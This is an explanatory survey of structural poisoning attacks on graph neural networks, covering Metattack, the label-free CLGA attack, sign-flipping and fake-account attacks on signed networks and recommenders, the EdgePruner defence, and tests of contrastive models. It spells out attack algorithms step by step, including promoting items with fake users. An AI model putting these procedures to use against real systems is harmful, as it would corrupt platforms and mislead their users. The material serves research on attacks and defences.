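# Structural poisoning of self-supervised, signed-network and recommender models, and whether defences transfer

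## Structural poisoning of graph models and the three settings

Structural poisoning is an attack on machine-learning models that learn from graphs, which are data made up of things and the links between them. The attacker adds, deletes or re-labels some of the links before the model trains on the graph, but leaves the attributes of the things, such as the text of a paper or the profile of a user, unchanged. Researchers first developed the attack against models that classify the members of a network. Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks* that it has since spread to self-supervised learning (training without labels), networks of trust and distrust, and recommender systems.

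Attackers may target links rather than attributes because links are often easier to change. A fraudster on a shopping site, for example, cannot edit other people's profiles, but can buy the same products as they do or leave ratings, and each purchase or rating adds a link to the site's data.

### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of $N$ nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table with a 1 in position $(i,j)$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. A second matrix, $X$, holds one row of features per node. In Cora, a citation network used in nearly every paper on this subject, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers in seven subject classes, the edges are 5,429 citations, and the features record which of 1,433 words each paper contains. The usual task is node classification, in which the model is given the classes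 of a few papers and predicts the rest.

A graph neural network (GNN) does this by mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. The most widely used version is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

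Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current vector for every node, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ adds an edge from each node to itself, so that each node keeps some of its own information. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ contains the row sums of $\tilde A$, and dividing by the square roots of these sums stops well-connected nodes from dominating the rest. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. A node's final vector is its embedding. After two layers, the embedding includes information from nodes two steps away, so an attacker can change the prediction for a node without changing any of that node's own edges.

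Mixing helps because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, so a paper's neighbours are evidence about its class. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer network that ignored the edges classified 56 per cent of nodes correctly, while a two-layer GCN classified 80 per cent correctly. The obvious attack is therefore to add false edges between unlike nodes, so that the model averages their features together.

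### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A poisoning attack changes the graph before the model is trained, and an evasion attack changes it afterwards, when the model's weights are fixed. Poisoning is the more natural threat in node classification, because the nodes to be classified are usually in the training graph from the start. It also does somewhat more damage than evasion. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reran seven attacks under common rules in over 453,000 experiments. With a single changed edge per target, the strongest of the seven, Nettack, caused models already trained to misclassify 27.8 per cent of target nodes, and models trained on the altered graph to misclassify 32.5 per cent.

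Those were targeted attacks, which aim at particular nodes. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall performance. Success at one does not imply success at the other, because a targeted attack can make the prediction for one account wrong without noticeably lowering overall accuracy.

Papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they define the last two terms differently. A white-box attacker knows the data, the model and its weights. Ngo and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who has the training data and labels but not the model, and so computes the attack on a surrogate, a stand-in model trained on the same data. *Adversarial Robustness of Link Sign Prediction in Signed Graphs* (Zhou, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for much the same attacker, who sees the whole training graph but nothing of the model. In *Poisoning Attacks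 to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018), a grey-box attacker knows which recommendation algorithm is in use but not its parameter, and a black-box attacker does not know the algorithm. A successful "black-box" attack may therefore still depend on the attacker having seen every edge.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker may alter. Rewiring edges between existing nodes requires some control over those nodes, which *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) treats as a severe limit on such attacks in practice. Adding new nodes is easier. On a social network, the attacker only has to create fake users and follow people, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*. In both cases, experiments give the attacker a budget, meaning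 a maximum number of edges, sign changes or fake accounts, often stated as a percentage of what the graph already contains.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An evasion attacker faces a fixed model and looks for the worst input. A poisoning attacker has to anticipate training, since every change to the graph changes the model that comes out. Researchers write this as a problem with two levels. For an attacker who may change up to $\Delta$ edges,

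$$\max_{\hat A}\; L_{\text{err}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A, X)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat A, X)\big), \quad \|\hat A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta.$$

In the outer line, the attacker chooses a poisoned graph $\hat A$ to maximise the trained model's error $L_{\text{err}}$. In the inner condition, the victim trains on that graph to find the weights $\theta^*$ that fit it best. The last condition sets the attacker's budget, with a factor of 2 because each undirected edge fills two cells of the matrix.

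Nobody solves this problem exactly. Cora-ML, a relative of Cora with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, has nearly four million pairs of nodes, and a budget of 5 per cent of the edges lets the attacker pick about 400 of those pairs. Testing any one selection properly would require retraining the model. An edge is also either present or absent, so the attacker cannot make small changes to the graph in a promising direction, as one ordinarily would when optimising a neural network.

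### Metattack

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the standard approximation. Its attack, called Metattack (or Mettack), was the first poisoning attack aimed at a node classifier's overall performance. It treats the graph as a training setting, like the learning rate, and calculates how a small change to the graph would affect the final loss.

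Suppose training runs for $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$. The loss at the end depends on the graph in two ways:

$$\frac{dL}{dA} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\big[\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)\big].$$

The term $\partial L/\partial A$ is the direct effect of an edge on predictions with the weights fixed, and an evasion attacker needs only this term. The other term is the effect of the edge on the weights, which a poisoning attacker traces back through every training step. Zügner and Günnemann call the sum of the two terms the meta-gradient.

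The attack then goes as follows.

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use it to guess the classes of the unlabelled nodes. The attacker does not know the true ones, so the guesses stand in for them.
2. Train the surrogate again from random weights on the current graph (100 steps in the experiments), and compute the meta-gradient $g_{uv}$ for every pair of nodes $(u,v)$.
3. Score each pair by $g_{uv}(1 - 2a_{uv})$, where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge exists. The bracket reverses the sign for existing edges, because the only thing one can do to those is delete them.
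4. Flip the pair with the highest score, unless the flip would cut a node off entirely or visibly distort the distribution of the number of edges per node.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The surrogate was a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between its layers. With 5 per cent of edges changed, the error rate of an ordinary GCN on Cora-ML rose from 16.6 to 24.5 per cent. On Citeseer, another citation network, changing the same share of edges made two graph models less accurate than a baseline that used only the words in each paper.

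The attack relies heavily on the part of the gradient that passes through training. When Zügner and Günnemann dropped this second term and kept only the direct effect, the error on Cora-ML reached just 17.2 per cent. They also poisoned 25 per cent of the edges and swapped weights between the clean and poisoned graphs. Weights learned on the clean graph worked nearly as well on the poisoned one, but weights learned on the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean one. The damage is therefore mostly in the weights, and cleaning the graph after training would be too late.

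It is less clear why these particular edges do so much harm. About 80 per cent of the changes were insertions, mostly between nodes of different classes, as expected from homophily. But a cruder attack that uses every true label to delete edges within classes and insert them between classes raised the error only to 18.0 per cent, so breaking homophily is evidently only part of the explanation.

The attack also carried over to DeepWalk, which learns embeddings from random walks and uses neither labels nor graph convolution, but its effect varied widely between datasets. The error of a classifier trained on DeepWalk's embeddings rose from 5.3 to 59.0 per cent on a network of political blogs, but did not rise on Citeseer. An attacker who saw only 30 per cent of the nodes also did harm, although changing 10 per cent of edges raised the GCN's error on Citeseer only from 28.5 to 28.7 per cent.

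Metattack is now seven years old and serves mainly as a benchmark, and later work has found weaknesses in it. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) traces its habit of flipping edges around labelled nodes to the surrogate's training loss, which covers only those nodes. Gradients are also an unreliable guide to discrete changes such as edge flips. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) show that two flips that each lower the model's loss when made alone can raise it when made together. Their evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, caused an additional accuracy drop of about 11 per cent on average compared with the best earlier attack, but they tested it on evasion, not poisoning.

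Other results suggest that the early papers made attacks look stronger than they are. Ngo and colleagues found that even undefended models misclassified only 5 to 28 per cent of targets with many edges, a group that the usual test selection under-represents. On a graph of 169,343 nodes, just three of their seven attacks finished within 120 hours. (They did not include Metattack, but it needs a gradient for every pair of nodes and has the same trouble with size.)

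Better features also help. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, ran Metattack on Cora with a budget of 20 per cent of edges. The accuracy of a GCN with plain word features fell from about 81 per cent to 74.6 per cent, while the best GCN with features from a language model kept 80.6 per cent. However, such figures are hard to compare across papers. Zhang and colleagues found that Metattack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 63.3 per cent with half that budget. The two groups used different training splits, which may explain part of the gap.

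### The three other settings

Attacks on other kinds of graph model have the same two-level form, but they differ in the quantity the attacker tries to worsen and the part of the graph the attacker can change.

| Setting | What the model produces | What the attacker changes | What counts as harm | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | A class for each node | Edges, added or deleted | Wrong classes | Accuracy |
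| Graph contrastive learning | Embeddings for later tasks | Edges, added or deleted | Worse results on those tasks | Accuracy, AUC |
| Signed networks | A sign for each link | Signs of existing links | Wrong signs | AUC, macro-F1, micro-F1 |
| Recommender systems | A ranked list for each user | Fake accounts and their ratings | A chosen item in many lists | Hit ratio, recall at K |

**Graph contrastive learning** trains a model with no labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of the graph, for instance by dropping some edges and blanking some features, and passes both through the same GNN. Each node then has two embeddings, $z_i$ and $z_i'$. Training pulls those two together and pushes the embeddings of different nodes apart, usually with a loss called InfoNCE. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, node $i$ contributes

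$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_i, z_i')/\tau}}{e^{s(z_i, z_i')/\tau} + \sum_{j\neq i}\left(e^{s(z_i, z_j)/\tau} + e^{s(z_i, z_j')/\tau}\right)},$$

where $s$ is a similarity such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The full loss adds the same expression with the two copies exchanged, and sums over all nodes. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when a node resembles its own other copy much more than it resembles anything else. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences count. In a graph of three nodes, let a node have similarity 0.8 to its other copy and 0 to the four remaining embeddings. At $\tau = 0.4$ the loss is 0.43; at $\tau = 0.2$ it is 0.07.

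The attack is difficult because the embeddings' later uses have not been decided and there may be no labels to target. Label-free attacks such as Zhang and colleagues' CLGA therefore raise the contrastive loss itself, on the assumption that this will also harm performance on later tasks.

**Signed networks** have positive edges for trust or friendship and negative ones for distrust or enmity, so the entries of $A$ are 1, −1 or 0. The task is link sign prediction, which means predicting whether a known connection is positive or negative. An attacker typically flips signs without adding or removing edges, which corresponds to giving false ratings. Metattack does not carry over directly because, as Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023) observe in *Black-Box Attacks against Signed Graph Analysis via Balance Poisoning*, it needs node labels and features, which the standard signed datasets lack. Their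 attack lowers the network's balance degree, the share of triangles with an even number of negative edges.

**Recommender systems** can treat their data as a graph with users on one side, items on the other, and an edge wherever a user has bought or rated an item. They output a list of the top K items for each user. The attacker usually wants to get a chosen item into as many lists as possible, rather than cause general damage, and does this by registering fake users. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) gives the usual limits on the number of fake users, the number of other items each one rates as cover, and the range of the scores. The recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked ranks items by a random walk over the graph and has no learned weights, so the inner level of the problem is the walk.

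### Measures of harm

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it does not depend on how common the positive cases are.

Recall at K measures the ordinary quality of a recommender. The evaluator hides some of the items each user chose and calculates the share of them that the model puts in that user's top K. The hit ratio measures the success of a promotion attack as the share of real users whose top K contains the attacker's item. The hit ratio can reach its maximum while recall barely changes, so steady recall is not evidence that an attack has failed. For example, an item forced into every user's top 20 has a hit ratio of 1 but pushes out at most one item that each user wanted.

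Metrics for signed networks need more care because most links are positive. For each sign, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that sign that are correct, recall is the share of links with that sign that the model finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for positive and negative links. Micro-F1 pools all links before computing F1, and it equals accuracy when every link gets exactly one of two signs.

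Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of trust ratings among bitcoin traders, has 22,650 positive links and 1,536 negative ones, so about 94 per cent are positive. A model that predicts "positive" for every link scores a micro-F1 of 0.94. It finds no distrusted traders, though finding them is the purpose of such a system. Its F1 is 0.97 on positive links and 0 on negative ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.48.

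Trained models can score close to constant guessing. After flipping 20 per cent of signs at random, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured a micro-F1 of 0.93 for SGCL, a contrastive model for signed networks. Its macro-F1 was 0.60, and their figures imply an F1 of about 0.24 on negative links. Micro-F1 can also rank models in the wrong order. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues (2023), RSGNN, a signed model built to withstand noise, had a micro-F1 of 0.88 with no attack, below the 0.94 that constant guessing would get. Its macro-F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.48 for constant guessing.

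## Attacking graph representations without labels

Most label-free attacks raise the model's training loss. They cannot target prediction error, because a self-supervised model outputs one vector per node, and a vector on its own is neither right nor wrong. Every embedding method has a loss that measures how badly the vectors fit the graph, and anyone who has the graph can compute it without labels.

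Both levels of the two-level problem then use the same loss. The victim trains vectors to fit the graph as well as possible, and the attacker alters the graph so that even the best vectors fit it badly. However, a high loss does not always make the vectors less useful in later tasks.

### Estimating the effect of one edge

*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) was the first paper to attack unsupervised embeddings by adding and removing edges. A month later, *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) used the same method but targeted a single downstream task, link prediction.

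Bojchevski and Günnemann's main victim was DeepWalk, which samples random walks over the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that occur close together in the walks. A gradient cannot pass through the sampling. They got around this with an earlier result that DeepWalk, under certain assumptions, amounts to factorising a matrix built from

$$M = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T} P^r\right) D^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1}A.$$

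$P^r$ contains the probabilities of walking from one node to another in $r$ steps, and $D$ contains the number of edges at each node. $T$ is the number of steps within which two nodes count as close, $b$ is a training setting, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum of the entries of $A$. DeepWalk in effect raises entries of this matrix below 1 to 1, takes the logarithm, and keeps the $K$ largest singular values of the result. The loss of the best embedding depends only on the discarded singular values and equals $\big(\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2\big)^{1/2}$. The attacker can therefore compute the loss from the singular values of the altered graph without training anything.

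Recomputing them for every possible edge would still take too long. Perturbation theory, which estimates how far an eigenvalue moves when a matrix changes slightly, provides a shortcut. Let $u$ and $\lambda$ solve $Au = \lambda Du$, with $u$ scaled so that $u^\top D u = 1$. Flipping the pair $(i,j)$ changes two entries of $A$ and two of $D$ by $\Delta w$, which is 1 for an insertion and −1 for a deletion. Dropping all terms beyond the first order gives

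$$\Delta\lambda \approx u^\top \Delta A\, u - \lambda\, u^\top \Delta D\, u = \Delta w\left(2u_iu_j - \lambda\,(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\right).$$

Suppose the embedding leaves out an eigenvalue of 0.1 whose eigenvector has the value 0.2 at both $i$ and $j$. With a few multiplications, we can estimate that adding an edge between them raises the eigenvalue by $0.08 - 0.008 = 0.072$, to about 0.17, so the embedding misses more of the graph. If the two values were 0.2 and −0.2, the same edge would lower the eigenvalue to about 0.01.

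The attack scores every existing edge for deletion and a random sample of absent edges for insertion (20,000 in the experiments), then makes the highest-scoring changes. Although the score ignores the logarithm and replaces the singular values with upper bounds, it had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss in a test on 20,000 possible flips in Cora. An estimate based on gradients, which are unreliable for changes as large as a flip, had a correlation of 0.11.

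The damage depended on the graph. On the network of political blogs, adding 6 per cent more edges reduced classification performance by more than 23 per cent. On Cora, deleting 6.3 per cent of the edges reduced DeepWalk's F1 score by 5.2 per cent and a GCN's by 2.3 per cent. The GCN lost more, 3.3 per cent, when the attacker deleted half as many edges, so effects of this size are partly noise. The attack still did harm when half the nodes were off limits. The chosen edges did not stand out by centrality or the number of neighbours at either end, so a defender could not find them with a simple rule based on those measures.

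### CLGA

The formula above depends on a link between random walks and matrix factorisation that graph contrastive learning lacks. Zhang and colleagues returned to using gradients for their attack, CLGA (Contrastive Loss Gradient Attack). They attacked GCA, a contrastive method whose encoder, the part that turns nodes into vectors, is a two-layer GCN. The attack works as follows.

1. Train the contrastive model on the current graph.
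2. Draw $K$ pairs of randomly altered copies of the graph, as the victim's own training does.
3. Pass each pair through the encoder, compute the contrastive loss, and take its gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix of each copy.
4. Add up all $2K$ gradient matrices.
5. Consider the existing edges whose total is negative and the absent edges whose total is positive. Flip the one with the largest absolute total, and never flip it back.
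6. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

Ideally the attacker would differentiate with respect to the original graph, but some random alterations, such as dropping nodes, block the gradient. The attacker has to use the gradients for the altered copies instead, and those gradients are biased.

Take two copies that are identical except that one edge survived in the first and not in the second. Its entries in the two adjacency matrices are $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$. As a toy model, let the loss near this point be $(a_1 - a_2)^2 + c\,(a_1 + a_2)/2$. The squared term is the penalty for disagreement between the copies, and $c$ is the edge's real effect. The gradients are then $2 + c/2$ for the first copy and $-2 + c/2$ for the second. With $c = 0.1$ they come to 2.05 and −1.95. Now take another edge, present in both copies, with a real effect of 0.5. It has a gradient of 0.25 in each. An attacker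 who looked only at the first copy would rank the unimportant edge eight times higher, just because the random dropping happened to remove it from the other copy. The sums are 0.1 and 0.5, which is the right order. (Zhang and colleagues give the signs in their own example the other way round, but they cancel either way.)

The problem is common. GCA dropped edges at rates of 0.3 and 0.4 in its two copies of the graph. If it did so independently and evenly, 46 per cent of edges would appear in exactly one copy of each pair. Summing over $K$ pairs also averages out subtler distortions, such as those caused by dropping nearby edges.

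CLGA holds the model's weights fixed and uses only the direct effect of an edge on the loss. This shortcut made Metattack much less effective, but it should do less harm here because CLGA's attacker and victim share the same loss, unlike Metattack's. Once training has converged, the weights are at a minimum of that loss, so a small shift in them barely changes it. The effect CLGA ignores, which is how an edge changes the loss by changing the weights, is then close to zero.

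Retraining after every flip takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues' version of Cora has 5,278 edges, so a budget of 10 per cent means about 527 flips and as many training runs. Each gradient matrix has 2,708² (7.3 million) entries and takes up about 29 megabytes. For a graph of 169,343 nodes, one such matrix would take up about 115 gigabytes.

In *EdgePruner*, Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2023) hit the memory limit much earlier. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card they could not run CLGA on four graphs of 7,650 to 34,493 nodes, so they attacked random subgraphs of 5,000 nodes instead. They saved time by training for only one pass per flip, which gave an attack about as strong as the original. One pass is far from convergence, so the attack evidently tolerates rough gradients.

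### Results on Cora

Zhang and colleagues trained GCA on each poisoned graph and then used its embeddings for two tasks. For node classification they fitted a logistic regression, and for link prediction a small neural network. These are the results on Cora with 10 per cent of edges changed, where lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Attack | Uses labels | Node accuracy | Link prediction AUC |
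|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | Yes | 0.617 | 0.850 |
| MinMax | Yes | 0.617 | 0.894 |
| DICE | Yes | 0.724 | 0.859 |
| PGD | Yes | 0.740 | 0.907 |
| Random-walk attack | No | 0.767 | 0.910 |
| CLGA | No | 0.681 | 0.842 |

MinMax and PGD follow the gradient of a classifier's loss. DICE randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes. Bojchevski and Günnemann developed the random-walk attack.

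CLGA was clearly the better of the two label-free attacks, but the damage it did is harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy for the clean graph. Under the random-walk attack, accuracy was 0.749 with 1 per cent of edges changed and 0.767 with 10 per cent, so that attack probably had almost no effect. If the clean accuracy was also about 0.77, CLGA lowered it by roughly 9 percentage points and Metattack by 15.

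Labels helped more on Citeseer, where Metattack reduced accuracy to 0.295 and CLGA only to 0.537. Even DICE reduced accuracy slightly more than CLGA there, to 0.525, and on the political blogs it reduced accuracy to 0.739, compared with 0.773 for CLGA. An attacker who knows the classes can therefore pick edges at random and still do as well as one who chooses them carefully using only the contrastive loss.

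On link prediction, the label-free attack CLGA caught up with Metattack. CLGA led by only 0.008 on Cora, and Metattack was ahead by even less at smaller budgets, so the two are best treated as tied.

The edges that Metattack changes may explain why its advantage is confined to classification. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* reports that, on Citeseer at a budget of 5 per cent, an average of 177.5 of about 182 changes were between a labelled and an unlabelled node, and only 0.5 were between two unlabelled nodes. A classifier fitted to the embeddings learns only from the labelled nodes, so distorting their vectors does disproportionate harm, whereas a link predictor does not depend on those nodes in particular.

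The same pattern appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained other models on the poisoned Cora graphs. A GCN trained with labels classified 76.9 per cent of nodes correctly on CLGA's graph and 63.3 per cent on Metattack's. DeepWalk's accuracy was 63.8 per cent under CLGA and 55.5 per cent under Metattack. In link prediction with the GCN, the two attacks were about equally effective, with AUCs of 0.815 for CLGA and 0.818 for Metattack. CLGA therefore harms models it was not designed to attack, but an attacker who has labels and expects the victim to train a classifier would do more damage by using them.

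### Does a higher loss mean worse embeddings?

The contrastive loss pushes each node's embedding away from those of all other nodes, including nodes of the same class, so the loss can rise while the embeddings become more useful.

An attacker who raises the InfoNCE loss may make the embeddings worthless, but may instead move them towards separating the classes perfectly. For example, consider a graph of 2,708 nodes, a temperature of 0.4 and a perfect match between each node's two embeddings. If different nodes have unrelated vectors, with a similarity of 0, the loss per node is 6.1. If the nodes fall into seven equal classes and all members of a class share one vector, the loss rises to 7.1, although a classifier could now separate the classes without error. If every node has the same vector, the loss reaches 8.6 and the embeddings are worthless.

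Experiments also show that a larger increase in loss does not always make the representations less useful. Bojchevski and Günnemann compared their attack with simple rules for choosing edges. Of these rules, deleting the edges between the best-connected nodes raised the loss the most, but it did not harm classification the most.

CLGA nevertheless does real harm, apparently because of the edges it picks. Kato and colleagues found that at a 10 per cent budget on Cora it added 528 edges and deleted none. The added edges joined papers with little vocabulary in common. The average cosine similarity of their word features was 0.029, compared with 0.167 for genuine edges. Joining unlike nodes damages a GCN, so the attack finds harmful edges even though its objective does not strictly require them.

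### Running the attack backwards

EdgePruner, the defence that Kato and colleagues built on these findings, is nearly CLGA in reverse. It trains the encoder for one pass on the suspect graph and sums the gradients over ten pairs of altered copies. It then deletes the edge whose removal should lower the contrastive loss the most, repeats this for up to 10 per cent of the edges, and returns the graph that had the lowest loss along the way. Because the gradients come from a model trained on poisoned data, EdgePruner deletes an edge only if the features of its two nodes are also sufficiently different.

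On Cora, CLGA reduced GCA's accuracy from about 84.1 to 80.4 per cent, and EdgePruner raised it to 81.7 per cent. Half the edges EdgePruner deleted were genuine. Without its feature test, accuracy was 79.8 per cent, slightly lower than with no defence, which is further evidence that the loss alone is an imperfect guide for defenders as well as attackers.

The largest gain was on Coauthor-CS, a network of computer scientists who have co-written papers, where accuracy rose from 81.3 to 90.9 per cent. The attacker had added about 80 per cent of the edges deleted there. But Kato and colleagues also cite a result of 90.3 per cent for that dataset from features alone, so discarding edges there should do little harm to accuracy. On the clean Cora graph, by contrast, EdgePruner lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, more than it recovered on the poisoned version.

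It also uses some labels, because Kato and colleagues chose the feature-test threshold that gave the best accuracy on validation data.

Kato and colleagues' test of EdgePruner against an attacker who knows about the defence is mild. This attacker knows that EdgePruner deletes at most 10 per cent of edges, and so changes 15 per cent. Accuracy on Cora was 77.2 per cent without the defence and 78.9 per cent with it. A better-informed attacker would change only edges between nodes similar enough to pass the feature test, because EdgePruner never deletes those edges, but they did not try this.

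### Newer targets

*VGFL-SA* (Chen and Zhou, 2025) applies CLGA's method to federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Here, the organisations hold different edges and features for the same nodes, as banks with customers in common might. By default, the attacker poisons the graphs of two out of five participants before training, without labels or any knowledge of the central server's model.

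The method again sums the gradients of a contrastive loss over two altered copies of the graph and flips one edge at a time, but it makes the copies differently. The chance that it changes an edge depends on how well connected the edge's nodes are, and it shuffles features among the nodes instead of blanking them out, so that no node gets values that could not occur in the data. Chen and Zhou report that it beat earlier label-free attacks and matched some label-based ones on some measures.

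Other kinds of self-supervised model have had less attention. A masked autoencoder, such as GraphMAE, hides some of the node features and learns to reconstruct them from the rest of the graph. Its reconstruction loss could in principle replace the contrastive loss in an attack like CLGA, but no edge-poisoning attack designed for these models appears to have been published. The closest work is *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026), which aims to let data owners spoil their graphs for unauthorised training. Its method uses labels and changes features but not edges. The damage carried over from supervised models to GraphMAE and to GRACE, a contrastive method.

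Recent attacks on pre-trained graph models mostly take place at a later stage than the one Kato and colleagues consider. Their attacker publishes a poisoned graph and waits for others to train encoders on it. Large pre-trained models seem a natural target for this kind of label-free poisoning, because it could damage every later use of a model at once.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPromptShield*, pre-trained a model on clean graphs and froze it. They then adapted it to a new graph by learning a prompt, a small addition to the node features, from a few labelled examples. Running Metattack on the new graph with a budget of 20 per cent was enough to distort the prompts that existing methods learned, even though the model stayed frozen. *SA²GFM* (2025) also tests poisoning after pre-training, in the few examples used for fine-tuning.

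In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) used evasion attacks rather than poisoning against six graph foundation models, which are pre-trained to work on graphs from many fields. One of them, OpenGraph, uses each graph's singular vectors to convert it into a common format. Ordinary gradient attacks on the graph's edges had almost no effect on this model.

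Kumar and Mishra therefore used perturbation theory again, this time to estimate how flipping an edge rotates the singular vectors. With a tenth of the edges changed, their attack cut OpenGraph's accuracy by 15 per cent, five times as much as random flips. Metattack and PGD, computed with labels on an ordinary GCN and transferred to OpenGraph, reduced accuracy even more.

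## Whether contrastive training resists structural attack

Graph contrastive learning trains a model to match randomly altered copies of the same graph, so the encoder should learn to ignore small changes to the edges. Structural attacks are also small changes to the edges, so it seems a contrastive model should resist them better than a model trained with labels on one intact graph.

The argument has some support from work on images and text, where contrastive training can make models harder to fool. The developers of GraphCL, a widely used graph method, also claimed that it improves robustness. But *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (Guerranti, Yi and colleagues, 2023) points out that GraphCL's evidence came only from synthetic graphs, and that other papers relied on random noise or on attacks computed for a different model.

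### Random changes and chosen changes

GCA and its simpler predecessor GRACE change edges only by deleting them, whereas attackers mostly add them. In *Homophily-Driven Sanitation View for Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2023) counted the edges changed by two attacks on Cora with a budget of 5 per cent. Metattack added 251 edges and deleted 2, and CLGA added 250 and deleted 3. Of the 501 added edges, 480 joined papers of different classes.

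Deleting edges affects a GCN differently from adding them. Suppose a node and its four neighbours all have the value 1 for some feature, and the model takes a plain average. Deleting any two neighbours leaves the average at 1, but adding two neighbours with the value −1 lowers it to about 0.43. An encoder can therefore give identical embeddings across copies of a graph with missing edges and still have no resistance to false edges.

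An attacker also searches for the few changes that do the most harm, which random changes rarely include. Guerranti and colleagues found that on Cora, random changes to 5 per cent of the edges lowered GCA's accuracy from 79.1 to 78.3 per cent. The same number of changes, chosen using the model's own gradients, lowered it to 61.6 per cent. The results were similar for a GCN trained with labels, whose accuracy fell from 77.6 per cent to 76.6 under random changes and 59.4 under chosen ones. Contrastive training therefore helped little even against random changes, because the GCN already tolerated them.

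### A test with adaptive attacks

Those figures come from a larger evaluation, which puts each contrastive model through three steps.

1. Train the encoder with its contrastive loss and no labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to its embeddings, using labels.
3. Freeze the classifier as well, and search for the changes to at most 5 per cent of edges that do most harm to the predictions.

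The supervised models train with labels in the usual way and then face the third step.

The attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker computes them with full knowledge of the model under test. Earlier papers often computed an attack on a GCN and applied it to a contrastive model. Such an attack may fail only because the two models have different weights, which makes the contrastive model look safer than it is.

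Guerranti and colleagues used three gradient attacks. PGD treats every possible edge as a number between 0 and 1, follows the gradient while staying within the budget, and finally converts the numbers back into whole edges. PR-BCD does this for a random block of node pairs at a time, keeping the promising pairs and replacing the others, so it needs far less memory. GR-BCD is a greedy version that flips the best pairs in each block straight away. They ran every experiment 15 times from different starting weights and reported whichever attack did the most damage. Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses,

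$$R = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}},$$

so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent counts as a loss of 25 per cent.

The first task was graph classification, in which the model assigns one class to a whole graph. The PROTEINS and DD datasets contain proteins, and NCI1 contains chemical compounds. The table gives the percentage of accuracy lost.

| Model | Training | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD |
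|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | With labels | 8.0 | 54.6 | 87.6 |
| GIN | With labels | 30.2 | 49.2 | 74.5 |
| GraphCL | Contrastive | 38.9 | 55.9 | 75.3 |
| InfoGraph | Contrastive | 50.8 | 78.1 | 68.9 |
| AD-GCL | Contrastive | 64.3 | 80.0 | 61.7 |

On PROTEINS, the GCN and AD-GCL both started at about 74 per cent accuracy, and the attacks reduced the GCN to 68.0 per cent and AD-GCL to 26.3. On DD, AD-GCL did better, ending at 29.2 per cent compared with 8.6 for the GCN. Both tasks have two classes, and a model can do far worse than guessing when an attacker picks the changes. Averaged over the three datasets, the two supervised models lost 50 and 51 per cent of their accuracy, and the three contrastive models lost 57, 66 and 69 per cent.

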